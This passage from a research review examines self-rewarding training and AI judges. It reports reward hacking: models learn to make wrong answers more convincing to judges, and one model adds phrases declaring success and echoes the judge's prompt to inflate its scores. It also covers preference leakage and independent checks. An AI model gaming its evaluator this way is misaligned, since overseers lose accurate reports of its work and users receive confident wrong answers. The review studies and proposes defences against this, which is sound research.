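| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3 | 35.5 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7 | 31.9 |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the win rates. A preference for its own model family can't explain the gain, because that would have favored the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. In blind comparisons on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models by growing margins.

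However, the answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the win rates. Scores on the two tests with fixed answers fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts were not very relevant to such tests, and the results fit their view that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.

The model also learned to grade from examples that were kept only if they matched human rankings. This training raised its agreement with people from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 more percentage points. The grading instructions also award a point for an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so they reward a model-like style by design.

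Later methods are meant to make the judge more reliable as training continues. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Meta-Rewarding has the model evaluate its own judgments and learn to judge better, in order to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. *CREAM* (2024) adjusts training according to how consistent the model's rankings are. It outperformed plain self-rewarding, and its gains continued over later rounds.

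A model's overall score can rise while some of its abilities decline. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), two existing methods raised a model's MT-Bench score from 6.34 over four rounds, one to 6.53 and the other to 6.56, but the models became worse at recognizing harmless and honest answers. A method that preserved the original mix of preferences raised the score to 6.88 and improved on both harmlessness and honesty.

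### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared a model's verdicts on its own answers with the correct answers, which the model never saw. Qwen3-4B solved grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so only 21 percent of its answers were right. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. In a longer test of five rounds, acceptance remained near 90 percent and accuracy showed no clear change.

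When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's verdicts, not by DPO.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. At 20 percent accuracy, the limit is 80 points, and the observed gap was 74. When the same model could reason before answering, it started at 84 percent accuracy, and its gap after training was only 9 points. The result is therefore a stronger warning about tasks a model usually fails than about tasks it usually gets right.

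Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

Gemma accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen did, so self-preference is a poor explanation for Qwen's leniency. The answers had become more convincing to judges in general. Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose less, which suggests that some of the errors were more convincing to certain judges than to others.

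Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem. When Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all had to accept an answer for it to pass, an average of 65 percent of the wrong answers still passed after training. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, so a model can also learn to get wrong answers past a panel.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it wrote its own answer before using the candidate answer. In a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when the instructions only asked it to recalculate. But the judge must be able to solve the problem, and the method made a small judge slightly worse at choosing among programs.

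Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, and found inflation in three of five runs. Using a reward from Qwen3-4B, which solved each problem without seeing Gemma's answer, prevented the inflation. Qwen3-4B had up to 2,048 tokens for its solution, while Gemma had only 256 for its verdict, so part of the advantage may come from extra computation rather than independence.

A model can also improve before it starts to exploit its judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training a model on its own evaluations first raised its accuracy, but with much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for only 1 percent of prompts prevented this drop. We therefore can't tell from Yuan and colleagues' two successful rounds what would happen over many more.

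Better judges may delay or prevent the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking in models trained with judges that don't reason before giving a verdict. Models trained with reasoning judges also improved according to a separate, larger judge, GPT-OSS 120B. Much of that improvement came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The improvement could be real, or the models could have found a trick that worked on both judges.

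*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict what an agent will see after an action. During training, it began adding phrases that declared the operation successful and repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. These easily spotted additions raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The developers therefore based part of the reward on fixed rules that such additions could not influence.

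### Preference leakage

A judge can also influence evaluation through the training data of a model it never judged during training. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher". If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, it may reward the student for habits it learned from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, identify three ways in which the teacher and the judge can be related:

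- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same model family.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged which copies gave better answers to new questions. The researchers repeated the experiment with copies of Qwen2.5-14B.

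The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. The difference is divided by that average, and the results for the two students in a pair are then averaged. If each student gets 60 percent from its own teacher and 40 percent from the other, the score is 20 percent. Both teachers judge the same answers, so the students' quality doesn't by itself produce a positive score.

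For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended strongly on how the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of the original teacher wrote the training data for a new student. The judge favored the new student nearly as much as it favored students trained directly on the teacher's data, so the bias persisted through another generation of training.

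Leakage does not always appear. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the average scores were −0.1 percent with Mistral students and 1.7 percent with Qwen students. The score measures only how the two judges differ, so it would not detect a preference they share.

The training method mattered too. The 23.6 percent came from students that learned to imitate a teacher's answers. The score was 5.2 percent when students were instead trained with DPO on the teacher's choices between two answers, a method closer to AI feedback. This suggests that a teacher's choices pass on less of its preferences than its text does, though the comparison covers only one pair of teachers.

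The judges were generally no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, while a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82 percent of the time. The students' answers therefore carried traces of their teachers, but the judges could favor those answers without recognizing them. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8 percent.

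Mixing in more data from other sources reduced leakage, but Li and colleagues found no clear share of teacher answers below which it disappeared. Even a small share may therefore matter, and developers often don't disclose which models wrote their training data, so it is hard to exclude every related judge.

### Favor over several rounds remains unmeasured

In several experiments, the gap between a judge's scores and the truth grew over rounds of refinement or training. None of them shows that the judge also increasingly favored its own answers over equally bad answers from other models. Researchers could test this by having the judge score both kinds of answers after every round, keeping the other models' answers the same. Until someone does, the feedback loop that Pombal and colleagues describe remains plausible but unproven.

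Results from single verdicts are also a poor guide to the direction of training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, nine of 20 models chose their own answers less often than expected. In a loop where all candidates come from the same model, a uniform penalty or bonus doesn't change their ranking. To predict the direction of training, researchers would need to know which of its own answers a model favors, and most tests of self-preference don't measure that.

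### Checks that can break the loop

The 2026 review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that a self-improving system cannot get better than the signal that evaluates it. A check helps if its errors are independent of the judge's preferences.

Programs that compare answers with known solutions or run software tests meet this condition best. Zhou's control and the 1 percent of prompts with correct answers both worked this way. Such programs require tasks with checkable results, and a model can still exploit gaps in the tests.

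Human labels cover more kinds of tasks, and having people label a sample from each round of training can show whether higher scores reflect better answers. But people can also be misled. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators.

An unrelated judge is cheaper but less independent. *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from another family regrade the model's answers every 20 training steps, and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. A growing count is a warning, but a stable count is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because both judges may be making the same mistakes.

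Developers can also avoid using the judge's verdicts to train the judge. *J-Zero* (2026) labels some answers by how the model produced them, ranking an answer built up from subtasks above one written in a single attempt. These labels don't depend on the judge's verdicts, but they assume that using subtasks produced a better answer.

Another option is to give the judge information that the model being trained lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge receives the source passage for each question, while the model receives only the question. The paper's main check on training is a set of new questions graded by the same judge. This check can show that the gains extend beyond the training questions, but a model that had learned to match the judge's preferences would also score well on it.
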